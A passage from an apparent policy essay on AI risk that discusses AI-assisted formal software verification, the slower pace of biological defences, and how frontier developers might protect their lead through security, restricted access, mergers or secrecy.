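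Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The project built on fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but can't try every possible input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the tested programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes.

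The proofs contain about 180 million lines. A separate program checks them, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points at which tests enter the libraries, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V chips. The x86 chips in many servers and personal computers are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux, probably the first such proof published. A program proven never to crash may still have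 other flaws, such as letting the wrong person log in, and ruling those out takes separate proofs.

Large programs take much more work. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in a language for proofs. By 9 November they had covered 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

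Verified code also protects only the people who install it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects AI to reduce the cost of writing proofs, but warns that organisations may be slow to adopt the results. Slow adoption limits patches too, although a verified library should need fewer replacements once it is installed.

### Why biology needs more time

A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and better AI speeds up only some of these steps. Pilz and colleagues warned that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, in which case even a better model might not help defenders enough.

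If biological defences closed 2% of the remaining weaknesses each month, 89% would remain after six months, and closing 95% would take more than twelve years. The 2% is an assumption, but even at 10% a month, more than half would remain after six months.

Some biological defences don't depend on knowing which disease is coming. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and governments can improve ventilation and outbreak detection. These measures take years, so work on them has to start before a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested", so it would be risky to assume these defences will be ready in time.

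Adaptation can replace a capability limit if defenders fix most of the weaknesses before the capability spreads, and if society can tolerate the damage attackers do through those that remain. This is plausible for some kinds of hacking and much less so for biological weapons. Someone usually has to hold the capability back until the defences are ready, so adaptation tends to shorten a capability limit rather than make it unnecessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends using the present "narrow window", while threats are still limited, to prepare society in addition to governing the models.

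Good defences still work once weights are open, because no model can exploit a repaired flaw. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore makes society's resilience part of the decision to release a model. A model that is too dangerous to release while defences are weak may be acceptable once they are strong. Under this approach, Moonshot would wait until defenders had repaired enough flaws, rather than for a fixed three months. But anyone can download the weights, including people who want to attack the countries with the weakest defences.

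### Protecting the lead itself

Developers usually try to gain a lead by moving faster, but they can also make it harder for rivals to catch up. A rival can catch up by building an equally capable model, stealing the leader's weights, or training its own model on the leader's answers.

Theft of a model's weights can end a developer's lead overnight. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. If the chance of theft is 5% a month, a developer has a 74% chance of keeping its weights secret for six months and a 54% chance for a year. Halving the monthly risk raises the one-year chance to 74%. Encryption and stricter access rules slow the developer's staff somewhat, but they don't make the model less useful to customers.

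Copying through answers is harder to prevent, because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's answers. The company can hide more of the model's reasoning, look for accounts that send suspiciously many similar requests, or turn away some customers. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, which its chief executive counts among its commercially costly decisions, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Stricter rules could also affect harmless work, because developers also use distillation to evaluate and validate models, according to the industry letter that Willison summarised.

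Developers could instead pool their projects. If two equal companies merged, they would have twice the computing power of a third company of the same size. At the growth rates used earlier, capacity doubles every 5.4 to 8.7 months, so the merged project would lead by that much if only computing power mattered. To lead by a year, it would need 2.6 to 4.6 times as much computing power as its nearest rival. Merging would also leave fewer competitors, which lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model.

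However, a merger would give a small group control of the most capable AI, and customers and employees who disagreed with its decisions would have fewer alternatives. Competition law might also forbid the merger. If a government backed the project, rival states might take greater risks to catch up because they feared that it would use its lead against them.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If a national project doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.4 and the risk of disaster at 60%. Export controls and secrecy could also extend the lead without improving safety if they made rivals more hostile.

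Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the leading developer is doing, as when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. Cotra notes that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. A developer that publishes less to protect its lead may therefore keep better safeguards from spreading.

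A lead over rivals can replace a capability limit only if it lasts long enough for the necessary safety work and the leader uses the time to do it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is doing this or just racing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei's reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, relies on his argument that a leading company can raise its rivals' safety standards. The purchases could give Anthropic time to be careful or help it race, depending on what it does once it is ahead.

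Open release removes much of this protection. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up whatever lead the model provided over anyone able to run it. If only its rivals publish their weights, the developer can still guard its own model, but the best open-weight model limits its lead.
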